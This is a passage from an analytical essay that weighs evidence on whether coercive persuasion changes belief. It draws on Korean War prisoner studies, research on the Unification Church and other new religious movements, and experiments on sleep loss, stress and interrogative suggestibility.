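The ritual did not produce converts among the airmen either. Biderman arranged responses on a scale from refusing to talk at all to identifying completely with the captor. Nobody reached complete identification, and prisoners under persistent pressure all ended up somewhere between the two extremes. A prisoner might write a confession and refuse to sign it, bargain for a lesser crime, or hide a message to outsiders in the text. Legal History Blog's *Cold War Interrogations* (2008) presents Biderman's work as a counterpoint to journalists such as Eugene Kinkead, who had attacked the prisoners' conduct, so Biderman had a reason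 to emphasise resistance. But Schein, who worked mostly with other prisoners, also found almost no conversion.

In *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, Farber, Harlow and West (1957) tried to explain why the captors' methods on Biderman's list work. The paper is theoretical and reports no new interviews. It grew out of an Air Force study group on survival training. They describe the prisoner's state as a mixture of debility (hunger, illness and fatigue), dependency on the captor for everything he needs, and dread of what may happen next. They argue that this state leads to confession indirectly, because any relief from it is a powerful reward and the prisoner learns to repeat whatever he was saying or doing when relief came.

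They point out that relief works best when it is unpredictable. Laboratory experiments had already shown that occasional, irregular rewards produce habits that last long after the rewards stop. Irregular relief also keeps the prisoner hoping, which matters because a prisoner who has lost hope is no use to an interrogator. A prisoner who has been alone long enough may welcome even an interrogator's threats as company.

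This seems to explain well why prisoners talked and signed. It explains belief much less well, because a reward can strengthen the habit of saying a sentence whether or not the speaker thinks it true. Farber and colleagues did not claim that it explained belief well, and they expected a man's old attitudes to return at home, where familiar people and places would bring them out.

In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination* (1956), Hinkle and Wolff examined the harder case of prisoners who confessed to crimes they had not committed, then seemed to believe their confessions and feel grateful to their captors. They found no secret technique behind this. They concluded that a controlled environment can manipulate behaviour within a certain range, and Biderman came to the same view from his study of airmen. Farber and colleagues say they reached essentially the same conclusions independently.

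### Collaboration, agreement and conversion

Counts of American prisoners who collaborated in Korea are nearly useless as evidence about belief. Schein reports estimates from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on the definition of collaboration. According to Farber and colleagues, Julius Segal's 1956 study of Army prisoners found that 15 per cent had cooperated unduly. By the strictest standard, which required every man to resist actively, 95 per cent had fallen short. About 80 per cent therefore neither cooperated unduly nor met the strictest standard.

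Even a clear act of collaboration can have innocent motives. Chinese captors sometimes told a senior officer that the whole group would be severely punished unless he signed a peace petition and ordered his men to sign. An officer who tried to find a compromise might save lives and still look like a collaborator to his subordinates.

Evidence about agreement comes mainly from the civilian prisons. Schein and colleagues compared how former prisoners behaved in captivity, on release and afterwards. They found several patterns, which they offered as prototypes because their sample was small.

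| Pattern | In prison | On release | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible influence | Refused to confess | Calm, hostile to Communism | Little change |
| Altered functioning | Confessed only to things he had done | Confused, tense | Sometimes months of numbness |
| Limited compliance | Confessed to something harmless | Objective, little guilt | Mostly resumed his career |
| Extensive compliance | Knowingly confessed to falsehoods | Hid away, or compulsively explained himself | Sharply increased hostility to Communism |
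| Unintegrated change | Confessed sincerely | Praised his captors in stock phrases | Re-evaluated it all within weeks to a year |
| Integrated change | Confessed sincerely | More settled and less reliant on slogans | Kept the new standards, though some wavered |

The people with unintegrated change fit the popular picture of a brainwashed prisoner and closely match Kelman's concept of identification. They seem to have believed what they said in Hong Kong, but the belief did not last once they were home and could check it against other information. Anyone who interviewed them only on the day of release would have overestimated the effect of thought reform.

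Some changes lasted. Several Americans went on believing that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, even when people in the United States reacted with hostility. Some became uneasy about money and ambition, or worried about talking down to people. But Schein and colleagues found no one, even in this group, who had switched their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. The changed prisoners were perhaps somewhat left-wing by American standards, but no more so than many people who had never been in a Chinese prison. The Chinese authorities had wanted obedience and commitment to the Party, so they may not have considered these cases successes.

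Soldiers in the Chinese Communist army faced daily demands to know the ideology, agree with it, and use it to justify or condemn the smallest details of their own behaviour. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) draws on interviews that a team from the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which worked for the US Army, conducted with 43 Chinese prisoners of war. The team found that how well a man had adapted to the system was unrelated to how loyal he was. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi stress that people can "learn without internalizing". The prisoners were talking to their captors' researchers, so they had an incentive to play down any loyalty they still felt. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat fluent, daily participation as a sign of belief.

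Schein suspected that thought reform might have gone deeper among the Chinese population at large than among Western prisoners, particularly among young idealists. But he also noted that public criticism surged when Mao briefly invited it, and that defectors reported people took part in the study sessions only superficially.

### Why refusing to go home is a poor measure of belief

When the Korean War ended, 21 American prisoners and one Briton chose to go to China, while roughly 4,400 Americans came home. The 21 were about 0.5 per cent of the Americans who survived to make the choice. They were about 0.3 per cent of the little over 7,000 Americans captured, but that total includes men who died in the camps before they could choose.

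Neither figure is a conversion rate. Farber and colleagues doubted that all 21 were really converted. A man who had informed on other prisoners might stay away, whatever his beliefs, because he could expect a court martial or a beating at home. Someone else might have had little to go back to. Counting the men who stayed away also misses converts who returned, since a convinced Communist might want to see his family or work for the cause in America. The best-documented cases of lasting change were civilians who had gone back to live in the United States.

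The Chinese prisoners held by the UN command show even more clearly that refusing repatriation is a poor measure of conversion. Of about 21,000, more than 14,000 went to Taiwan instead of returning to China, a refusal rate well over 100 times that in the Chinese camps. But many of these men had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists absorbed them into their own forces, so they may not have needed converting. Some feared punishment at home for having surrendered. Prisoners could also refuse out of fear of other prisoners, because in several UN-run compounds anti-Communists beat men who wanted to go back, forcibly tattooed them with anti-Communist slogans, and killed some of them.

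### Were the civilian prisons different?

I largely agree with the objection that the Korean camps were a poor test of thought reform. The camps had too few skilled interrogators for the number of prisoners, and the Chinese mainly wanted to use the prisoners for propaganda.

Schein estimates that no more than about 50 Americans and Europeans went through the full prison process. He reports "several" lasting changes. If that means five people, the rate is about one in ten, far higher than any rate in Korea.

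The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prisons, though, because the prisoners differed too. The civilians had chosen to live in China, and many were in prison for three to five years. Schein thought nobody changed genuinely without some predisposition, such as uncertainty about their own values or a tendency to feel guilty about privilege. Prisoners' earlier experience of the Communists also mattered. Someone who had watched the orderly takeover of Peking was more open to persuasion, while seeing a single act of brutality could almost "inoculate" a person against it. This looks more like ordinary judgement about whether to trust a source than a breakdown of the nervous system.

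Hunger and fear don't explain the difference either. The soldiers went through a winter that killed more than 40 per cent of them, and hardly any converted. The group cell is a more likely explanation because it combined captivity with months of argument from people who believed what they were saying. But there was no comparison group that was free to leave, so we don't know how much captivity added. The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* calls the extent to which prisoners changed against their will "still debated".

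The interviews could mislead in both directions. Many returned soldiers were accused of collaborating, and some faced charges and long prison sentences, according to *Spotlight on History*, an article on the Cold War psychology of interrogation. A soldier who still sympathized somewhat with his captors would have been unwise to tell an Army psychiatrist, so "virtually none" may be an undercount. But a man who had collaborated for cigarettes had a motive to describe the pressure as irresistible. Even honest witnesses can misremember. Farber and colleagues argue that a man back among friends no longer feels or thinks as he did in prison, and can't easily reconstruct that state of mind. He may sincerely deny having believed something he did believe at the time.

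Schein and colleagues reduced some of these problems by interviewing their fifteen civilians three to five years after their captivity. By then, fear of the guards or a bargain with them could not easily explain why someone still said he was guilty. The Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, the CIA front that paid Cameron, also supported their project. The agency was looking for ways to control behaviour, so its funding probably doesn't explain their finding that the Chinese had no new method of controlling the mind.

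## Intense groups that people can leave

Among groups that people could leave, the new religious movements that spread through the West in the 1960s and 1970s are the closest comparison to the Peking group cells. Some of them surrounded recruits with believers, limited their contact with outsiders and kept emotions high, but recruits joined by choice and could usually leave.

The Unification Church drew the most attention. Sun Myung Moon founded it in Seoul in 1954, and his followers, popularly known as "Moonies", believed that he was the Messiah. In *The Unification Church*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) describes its Western converts as mostly young, white, middle-class and well educated. They spent long hours raising money and recruiting on the street, and they married partners Moon had picked for them. Many parents thought only brainwashing could explain this. Some paid "deprogrammers"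 to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the church.

This explanation gained support after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. But people could hardly leave Jonestown, which was in the jungle. According to Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, gunmen shot several people who tried to escape.

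### Barker's workshop study

A member of the Unification Church invited Barker to study it because he feared that another sociologist would rely on the press and a disaffected former member. She spent about two years negotiating her terms, which included outside funding and a complete list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in church centres for days or weeks at a time. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists her questionnaire samples as 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend a workshop.

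Throughout 1979 Barker also tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area. Church members never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, reports that 90 per cent of the guests did not join, and that most who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book on the study in The Spectator (1984), 10 per cent joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. Some later summaries put the share who joined at 8 per cent instead of 10.

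Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, studied 104 potential converts in the United States who began a 21-day programme. After the first two days, 71 per cent dropped out, and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who stayed beyond the first two days liked the group more and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than those who dropped out later, but they believed no more of its creed and felt no closer to it.

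Only about nine of the 104 participants converted, so Galanter could easily have missed a modest difference in belief between them and those who went home. If the result holds, some of those who went home were about as fully persuaded as the converts. They may have left because they had more in their lives outside the group.

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and her figures are hard to read any other way. They are much weaker evidence on whether the workshops influenced people at all. Without the workshops, presumably almost none of the same thousand people would have given up their careers for Moon, so even 4 per cent could reflect real influence. Some defenders of the brainwashing account compare this figure with the evangelist Billy Graham's revival meetings, where only about 1 per cent of the audience came forward, and those people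 then went back to their jobs. But Barker's guests had already agreed to give up a weekend, so they were probably more interested than a stadium crowd. A better comparison would be with people who applied for a workshop and could not get a place.

Other defenders say that mind control is defined by its conditions, so it can fail on most people and still count as mind control. Under this definition, recruitment figures can't refute the theory, but they can't support it either.

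Guests who reached the third week had chosen several times to stay, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how the same workshop would affect a person picked at random. The converts' children are a useful check because they never chose to join. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort to grow up in the movement had left it, although, unlike their parents, they had never gone through a conversion.

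Outsiders rarely noticed how many people left. Barker writes in *New Religious Movements* that the movements didn't want to publicize how many members left, and their opponents didn't want to admit that supposed victims of mind control were leaving of their own accord. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against the Unification Church, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since most converts soon left.

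Leaving was not always simple, though. One visitor to a seven-day workshop at Barrytown, New York, later recalled asking to go home when it ended. The hosts promised to call a taxi but never did, and then the visitor's backpack disappeared until the visitor threatened to sue. This was far less coercive than imprisonment, but some guests probably found it easier to stay than to make a scene. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes attending a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity, expecting to see brainwashing. She didn't see any, but she was struck by how much the members' subtle social methods influenced her.

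### Can influence be coercive without force?

The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argued that a well-organised group can do without physical force much of what the Chinese did with it. Singer, in *The process of brainwashing*, thought that "brainwashing" and "exploitative persuasion" came close to describing what she meant. *Brainwashing (Debate)*, an encyclopedia article that is sceptical of the theory, lists her six conditions:

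- The group keeps the person from realising that it has a programme for changing them.
- It controls their surroundings, including the information and people they encounter.
- It makes them feel afraid, dependent and powerless.
- It gets rid of their old attitudes and behaviour.
- It instils new ones.
- It gives them a closed system of logic for interpreting everything they learn.

The first condition, that recruits don't know the group wants to change them, partly replaces physical confinement. The prisoner in Peking knew his captors wanted to reform him, whereas a recruit who thinks he is on a weekend retreat has no reason to resist.

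Singer and Ofshe could cite Lifton's university cases. *Extreme Influence*, which draws heavily on their work, reports that a few people had lasting changes of belief, many had temporary ones, and some firmly resisted, whether or not they were confined.

A group can keep its members in line without guards by requiring them to report their own and each other's doubts to the leaders, who treat doubt as a sin, an illness or a failure to understand. A member who has doubts therefore never hears anyone else express any, and can't tell whether many others privately agree with him. These rules can make a group appear unanimous even when its members disagree, whereas Asch had to use confederates to create unanimity in his experiments.

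Yet *Extreme Influence* calls such programmes "abject failures" at producing changes in belief that last outside the group. It regards them mainly as training for a role, in which people learn to talk, reason and take orders as members should. This view of lasting belief is much closer to Barker's than the court disputes between the two camps suggest.

The forensic psychologist Dick Anthony, the sociologist Thomas Robbins and other critics replied that Singer and Ofshe had misread Schein and Lifton. Those studies found a lot of compliance under force but little lasting conversion, so they can't support a theory in which groups take over people's wills without force. According to *Brainwashing (Debate)*, only two of Lifton's forty subjects kept their new positions once beyond Communist control, and both had already been inclined towards all-embracing ideologies. But that article, which takes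 the critics' side, misreads Schein too. It claims that he found no conversions, although he and his colleagues described several civilians whose new views lasted for years. The critics' objection is strong against the claim that recruits lose their free will, but much weaker against the more modest claim that a group can change what members believe for as long as they stay.

Another objection, made by Robbins in *Constructing cultist mind control*, is that brainwashing theorists treat hostile former members as wholly truthful but dismiss current members as insincere or deluded. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, adds that the brainwashing explanation suits nearly everyone because it blames only the group for the person's decision to join.

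Two surveys show how much an account of these groups can depend on which former members are asked. Conway, Siegelman and Coggins surveyed 426 people, of whom 70 per cent had gone through deprogramming and 44 per cent came from the Unification Church. In Langone's survey of 301 people, 13 per cent had gone through deprogramming and 5 per cent came from the Unification Church. The average stay was 2.7 years in the first sample and 6.7 years in the second. A theory based on the first survey would mostly describe young people whom deprogrammers had removed from a handful of groups.

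According to Barker, researchers have repeatedly found that people who left on their own condemn their old group much less than deprogrammed people do. Deprogrammers may have taught the people they worked on to see themselves as victims. But parents may also have hired deprogrammers in the most alarming cases, in which case the harsher accounts could be accurate. Current members' accounts are no more reliable if their group punishes them for expressing doubt.

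Deprogramming itself fits Schein's definition of coercive persuasion, since deprogrammers confined people and argued with them until they gave in. In Langone's 1984 survey of parents who had tried it, 63 per cent of attempts ended with the child leaving the group. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because most of Barker's converts left within two years without being deprogrammed.

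### What the American Psychological Association decided

In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. Its members included Langone and Louis Jolyon West, a co-author of the paper on debility, dependency and dread. They completed their report in November 1986. One of the association's boards rejected it in May 1987, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board also warned the members not to use their appointment to suggest that the association agreed with them.

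The board rejected the report but left open whether coercive persuasion exists. It ended its memo by saying that it lacked "sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position". Earlier that year, in February, the association had signed a brief to the California Supreme Court that called Singer's ideas uninformed speculation. In March it asked to withdraw its signature because it considered the conclusion premature.

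Singer and Ofshe themselves encouraged the stronger reading when they sued the association and other scholars in 1992. In their court papers, they described the board's decision as a rejection of the theory's scientific validity. They lost in 1994, when the court treated the dispute as an academic debate protected by the First Amendment.

Other courts were divided. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed brainwashing claims in fraud cases that involved flagrant deception. In 1990 a federal judge excluded mind-control testimony from a fraud trial because it lacked scientific standing. These rulings are evidence of what the law allowed and how judges saw expert opinion, but they add nothing to Barker's or Galanter's data on what people in the groups believed.

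### Why people stay

In a 1998 paper on "exit costs", the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed that brainwashing is a way of keeping members and has little to do with recruiting them. According to *Brainwashing (Debate)*, he held that the process may work on only a few people, who may take part willingly.

An exit cost is anything a person would lose by leaving a group. Some groups forbid members to have outside careers, form independent families or build up savings, so a member who leaves after ten years may have no money, work history or friends outside the group. Other exit costs exist only in the member's mind. Someone who believes that leaving means damnation has a very strong reason to stay, even if leaving is physically easy.

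A member's reason for staying affects what we can infer about his beliefs. If he stays because he has nowhere else to live, he may have stopped believing years ago, in which case he prays every day only to comply. If he stays because he fears damnation, he still believes in it, and he may feel trapped without doubting the doctrine.

The 90 per cent of guests who never joined are no evidence against Zablocki's proposal, because his claim is about members. The departure of most converts within two years is harder for him to explain. He can reply that the process affects only a minority, and that researchers should look for it among people who have been members for a decade. But ordinary selection would also produce a loyal minority. Suppose that 100 people join a group, 40 suited to the life and 60 doubtful, and all the doubters leave within two years. The remaining 40 will look firmly attached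 to the group even if nobody has pressured them.

To separate selection from influence, a researcher would need to question applicants in confidence before their first workshop, then admit some by lottery and make the others wait. If the people who attended believed more afterward than those still waiting, the workshop caused the difference. Testing Zablocki's proposal would mean following the joiners for years, including those who left, and asking separately about their beliefs and what they would lose by leaving. If exit costs matter, among members who believe equally strongly, those with the most to lose should stay longest. On an ordinary account of conversion and disillusionment, people should mostly leave soon after they stop believing.

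A sudden drop in what members lose by leaving would also be informative, for example when a leader dies and the group returns its members' savings. Members who had stayed because of the money should leave quickly and say they had doubted for years. Members whose beliefs had really changed should keep believing for at least a while after the group breaks up. If they changed through identification, in Kelman's sense, their belief should fade as they lose touch with one another.

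## Sleep loss and acute stress in controlled studies

Researchers can randomly assign people to stay awake all night, which they can hardly do with joining a commune. Random assignment lets them test one part of Sargant's theory by itself, the claim that exhausted people become more suggestible.

Interrogators have long acted as if the claim were true. According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* (2016), the seventeenth-century English witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins kept his first victim awake for three nights. During the fourth night, she confessed to being a witch and incriminated five other women. We can't tell whether she had come to believe her confession or only wanted to sleep, and most experiments on sleep loss have the same problem.

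### How the Gudjonsson scale works

The standard measure of suggestibility under questioning is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson introduced in the 1980s. It has two versions with different stories. In one, a thief attacks a woman on holiday in Spain and takes her handbag. In the other, a couple called Anna and John rescue a boy whose bicycle is running away down a steep slope. The procedure is the same for both:

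1. The interviewer reads the story aloud.
2. The listener repeats everything they remember, usually once straight away and again about 50 minutes later.
3. The interviewer asks 20 questions. Fifteen are misleading, because they suggest something that the story didn't contain. The other five are neutral and help to hide the purpose of the test.
4. However well the listener did, the interviewer says that they made a number of errors, must go through the questions again and should try to be more accurate.
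5. The interviewer repeats all 20 questions.

Yield 1 is the number of misleading questions the listener goes along with before the criticism, and Yield 2 is the number afterwards. Shift is how many of the 20 answers the listener clearly changes. The total score is Yield 1 plus Shift, with a maximum of 35.

*Sleep does not cause false memories on a story-based test of suggestibility* (Van Rijn, Carter and colleagues, 2017) prints four of the misleading questions from the bicycle version. The answers in this table and the neutral question at the end are invented.

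| Question | What the story said | First answer | Answer after criticism | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the husband a bank director? | He worked in a bank | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder? | He caught hold of the bicycle | Neither | The shoulder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Was the boy frightened of riding the bicycle again? | He appeared very frightened | Yes | Don't know | 1 | 0 | 1 |
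| Did the couple have a skiing cottage in the mountains? | They had gone skiing with friends | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the boy call for help? (neutral) | He did | Yes | No | – | – | 1 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 2 | 3 |

This listener has a total score of 5, from a Yield 1 score of 2 and a Shift score of 3, but they accepted as many false suggestions after the criticism as before it. Shift counts changes in either direction, including corrections of earlier mistakes, so someone who answers erratically can get a high Shift score without becoming easier to mislead.

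Scores also depend heavily on who takes the test and how. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, tested 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15, who went along with an average of 7.5 of the 15 misleading questions when first asked. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, tested 560 university students, who read the handbag story on a screen and gave way on an average of 1.4. The two studies differ in age, story and format, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group that took the same test in the same way.

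Gudjonsson and colleagues acknowledge that people who say yes to a misleading question may only be complying. The schoolchildren in their study also filled in a 20-item questionnaire about how readily they go along with other people, and their scores correlated fairly strongly with Yield 1 (0.50, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

A week later the children retold the story, and their versions included an average of only 0.7 details from the misleading questions. This is evidence that some suggestions took hold, but it may undercount them. The children recalled fewer than 11 of the true story's 40 details, so they could also have forgotten suggestions they had believed. A child might also believe that the husband was a bank director and not think to mention it. We therefore can't conclude that nine-tenths of the yielding was mere politeness.

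### Blagrove's tired listeners

The psychologist Mark Blagrove used the scale to test whether sleep loss makes people more suggestible, and his results are mixed. In *Interrogative suggestibility* (1994), Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe report that sleep-deprived people remembered the story less well and reacted more slowly than rested controls. They were no more likely to go along with the misleading questions at first, but they changed significantly more of their answers after the criticism.

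This could mean that tired people yield more easily to social pressure. Blagrove and colleagues preferred the explanation that sleep loss makes performance more variable. Someone who can barely concentrate may answer the same question differently the second time, whatever the interviewer says in between. A control group that heard the questions twice without any criticism would help separate these explanations. Other researchers have since devised a neutral script for this purpose, in which the interviewer thanks the listener and says they only want to check that they recorded the answers correctly.

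Blagrove found higher suggestibility after sleep loss in a 1996 study, which van Rijn and colleagues summarise. He suggested that tired people might confuse the story with the questions about it, or might lack the motivation and confidence to stand by their own answers. Blagrove and Akehurst tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (2000). They compared 48 people who had been awake for 29 to 50 hours with 45 controls, and asked both groups to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The tired group was again more suggestible, but no less confident.

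Blagrove and Akehurst concluded that sleep loss had damaged source memory, the memory of where information came from. A tired listener might remember a skiing cottage but forget that the detail came from the interviewer. The same sleep-deprived participants underestimated how well they had done on logic puzzles, so they weren't overconfident about everything.

If this explanation is right, sleep loss changed what some people believed about the story and didn't just make them more agreeable. The finding is the most direct evidence of belief change in any of these sleep experiments, but it is still indirect, because a person who says yes to please an interviewer may also claim to be sure. The beliefs were also trivial, since participants had no stake in whether a fictional couple owned a cottage.

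A weaker memory doesn't necessarily make people easier to mislead. Van Rijn and colleagues had 94 people hear the bicycle story and answer the questions 12 hours later, after either a night's sleep or an ordinary day awake. Those who had stayed awake forgot more of the story but accepted no more false suggestions than those who had slept. An ordinary day awake is much milder than 29 hours without sleep. But Blagrove's 1994 group, who had lost much more sleep than van Rijn's participants, also remembered less without yielding more the first time they were questioned.

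### Signing a false statement after a night awake

The best-known experiment on exhaustion and confession measured whether people would confess, which is closer to what an interrogator wants. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, adapted a 1996 experiment in which researchers accused students of crashing a computer. Their participants were 88 Michigan State University undergraduates, who came to the laboratory three times for course credit.

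At the first session, the students were warned before starting computer tasks never to press the Escape key, because this could destroy valuable data. An accidental press was very unlikely, because the key is in the corner of the keyboard and a member of staff watched them. About a week later, they returned at ten in the evening. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, while staff kept the other half awake all night.

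In the morning, each student read a statement describing their time in the laboratory, supposedly written by a member of staff. Most of it was true, but it falsely claimed that the student had pressed Escape during the first session and compromised the data. The researchers asked the student to tick a box confirming that the statement was accurate and type their name underneath. If a student refused, the researchers showed them the statement again and repeated the request.

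| | Rested (44 students) | Awake all night (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Signed after one or two requests | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

A night awake raised the share of students who signed at the first request by 32 percentage points, from 18% (8 of 44) to 50% (22 of 44). Frenda and colleagues report this as odds 4.5 times as high, which is easy to misread as "4.5 times as likely". The odds compare signers with refusers, and were 8 to 36 in the rested group and 22 to 22 in the sleepless group. The sleepless students were 2.75 times as likely to sign. With 44 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.7 and 11.8.

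A polite second request also raised the share of rested students who signed the false accusation by about 20 points, to nearly four in ten. That increase was roughly two-thirds of what a whole night without sleep had added at the first request.

A week before the night in the laboratory, the students had answered three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Sleep loss had a markedly larger effect on students who tended to give the quick answer. Students who described themselves as very sleepy were also more likely to sign, whichever group they were in. Mood did not differ between those who signed and those who refused, so low mood doesn't seem to explain why the tired students signed.

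Exhausted students might not have taken in what they were signing, so Frenda and colleagues checked their attention with a list of laboratory activities that included some absurd ones, such as drinking a beer. Only two students failed the check, one from each group, and excluding them did not change the results. Nearly all the students could therefore read and understand the materials that morning, although a student could have passed the check and still skimmed the statement.

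However, the researchers measured whether students signed, not whether those who signed believed the accusation. Some may have concluded that they must have hit the key a week earlier, and others may only have wanted to go to bed. The students faced no known penalty for signing, whereas a murder suspect might face decades in prison. They also gave no detailed account of how or why they had hit the key, which police usually obtain in a criminal confession. So the experiment is good evidence that one night awake makes people more likely to comply with a low-stakes request, but it doesn't show how much of this effect would remain if signing carried a serious penalty.

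### From the laboratory to the interrogation room

*How sleep disruption impacts the evidentiary value of statements and confessions*, a 2026 paper by the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Breanna Curran and the law professor Richard Leo, synthesizes this research for the courts. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole*, evidence on the subject is still limited. Krizan, Curran and Leo propose that fatigue damages statements by making recollections unreliable, making questioning harder to bear, and impairing reasoning. They also suggest benchmarks for judging how impaired someone is likely to be.

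| Impairment | Time without sleep | Or four hours' sleep a night for |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 24 hours | 2 days |
| High | 48 hours | 4 days |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 1 week |

The benchmarks seem sensible as a warning that a tired suspect's words need extra scrutiny, but they are not measured rates of false confession. Frenda's students belong roughly in the lowest tier. Krizan justifies the tier above partly by noting that 48 hours exceeds the 36 hours of non-stop questioning that the US Supreme Court called inherently coercive in 1944, a legal comparison rather than an experimental result. He says that 72 hours would bring on psychosis, a state in which someone might believe almost anything, but a passing delusion is not a lasting change in belief.

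An earlier review, *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024), argues that sleep loss could contribute both to confessions people make just to end the questioning and to those they come to believe. The evidence for the first kind is stronger. A tired person badly wants to rest and avoids effort, and agreeing with the interrogator promises relief. The argument for the second kind is mostly an inference from the finding that sleep loss impairs memory and attention. A tired suspect who hears that the police have his DNA may therefore be more easily confused into believing he is guilty.

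Real cases can't isolate the effect of fatigue because other pressures are present too. Krizan and Curran cite an analysis of proven false confessions in which interrogations averaged 16 hours. A suspect questioned for 16 hours is tired, but he has also heard the accusation far more often than someone questioned for two.

Memory experiments suggest that the timing of sleep loss matters. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories*, Frenda, Patihis and colleagues (2014) showed people an event and later gave them false information about it. Participants who were already short of sleep when they saw the event took more of the false details into their memories. Losing sleep only after the event had no significant effect. A suspect under interrogation who was well rested on the day of the crime but lost sleep at the police station is more like the participants who lost sleep afterward, while a witness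 who saw a robbery at the end of a double shift is more like those who were already short of sleep.

Sleep loss also reduces how much accurate information an interrogator gets. *ISU study*, a Radio Iowa report (Hanson, 2021), describes an experiment in which Krizan's team questioned about 140 volunteers. Half of them had lost up to eight hours of sleep over two days, and they gave about 7 per cent fewer pieces of critical information than the others. The effect is small, but it runs against the idea that fatigue simply makes people reveal more.

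### Soldiers in a mock prison camp

Stress is harder to study than sleep loss because ethics committees would not let researchers frighten volunteers as severely as a real captor does. The psychiatrist Charles Morgan partly avoided this problem by studying trainees at American military survival schools, where training already includes a realistic mock prison camp.

Morgan and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, tested more than 500 trainees. After about 12 hours of confinement in a camp, each trainee went through two interrogations of roughly 40 minutes each, one with physical confrontation and one without. A day after leaving the camp, when they had eaten and slept, the trainees tried to pick out an interrogator. In a live line-up, 62 per cent correctly identified the interrogator from the milder session,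 but only 30 per cent identified the one who had physically confronted them.

This is strong evidence that intense stress can impair memory for faces, even among trained soldiers. It doesn't show that stress makes people suggestible, because nobody was trying to persuade the trainees of anything.

In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (2013), Morgan and colleagues gave some of more than 800 trainees misleading information after the interrogation, for example about whether the interrogator had worn glasses or carried a weapon. The misled trainees remembered these false details more often than the others and were worse at identifying the interrogator. So memories of a frightening, recent and personal experience can be distorted. But all the trainees had been through the camp, so the comparison measures the effect of the misinformation, not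 whether stress made them easier to mislead. Showing that would have required a similar group that received the same false details about a calm interview.

Some laboratory experiments that make this comparison have found the reverse. In Ridley and Clifford's *The effects of anxious mood induction on suggestibility to misleading post-event information* (2004), participants who were made anxious accepted less misleading information than the others. Schmidt and colleagues reported a similar result for stress in *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory* (2014).

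The results may conflict because stress affects whatever a person is learning at the time. Stress during an event may leave a poor memory that later suggestions can easily fill in, while stress just before a suggestion may keep the person from taking it in. Anxious people may also be more suspicious of what they hear. Laboratory stress is brief and mild, so these results don't rule out a different effect in a prison cell, but they count against any general rule that frightened people accept what others tell them.

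### Baron's hypothesis about attention

In *Arousal, Capacity, and Intense Indoctrination* (2000), the social psychologist Robert Baron offered a more modest alternative to Sargant's theory of nervous collapse. He argued that fear, fatigue and constant activity use up a person's attention. With less attention left for examining what they hear, people rely on shortcuts, such as how sure the speaker sounds or how many others agree. In his account, they miss the flaws in a bad argument, and their old beliefs don't have to be erased first.

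A person who isn't examining arguments will miss the strengths of a good one as well as the flaws of a bad one, which the popular picture of brainwashing leaves out. Suppose a strong argument moves rested listeners 12 points on a 100-point agreement scale and a weak one moves them 2. If Baron is right, the figures for exhausted listeners might be 7 and 6. Exhaustion would then help a propagandist with weak arguments and hurt one with strong arguments.

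Experiments on distraction fit this prediction well. In *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a message while keeping track of flashes on a screen. The more the flashes distracted them, the more they agreed with a message that used weak arguments and the less they agreed with one that used strong arguments. Some evidence also supports the role of arousal. In *The Effects of Physiological Arousal on Information Processing and Persuasion*, Sanbonmatsu and Kardes (1988) found that people who were highly aroused after exercise paid more attention to who was endorsing a product and less to the quality of the arguments for it.

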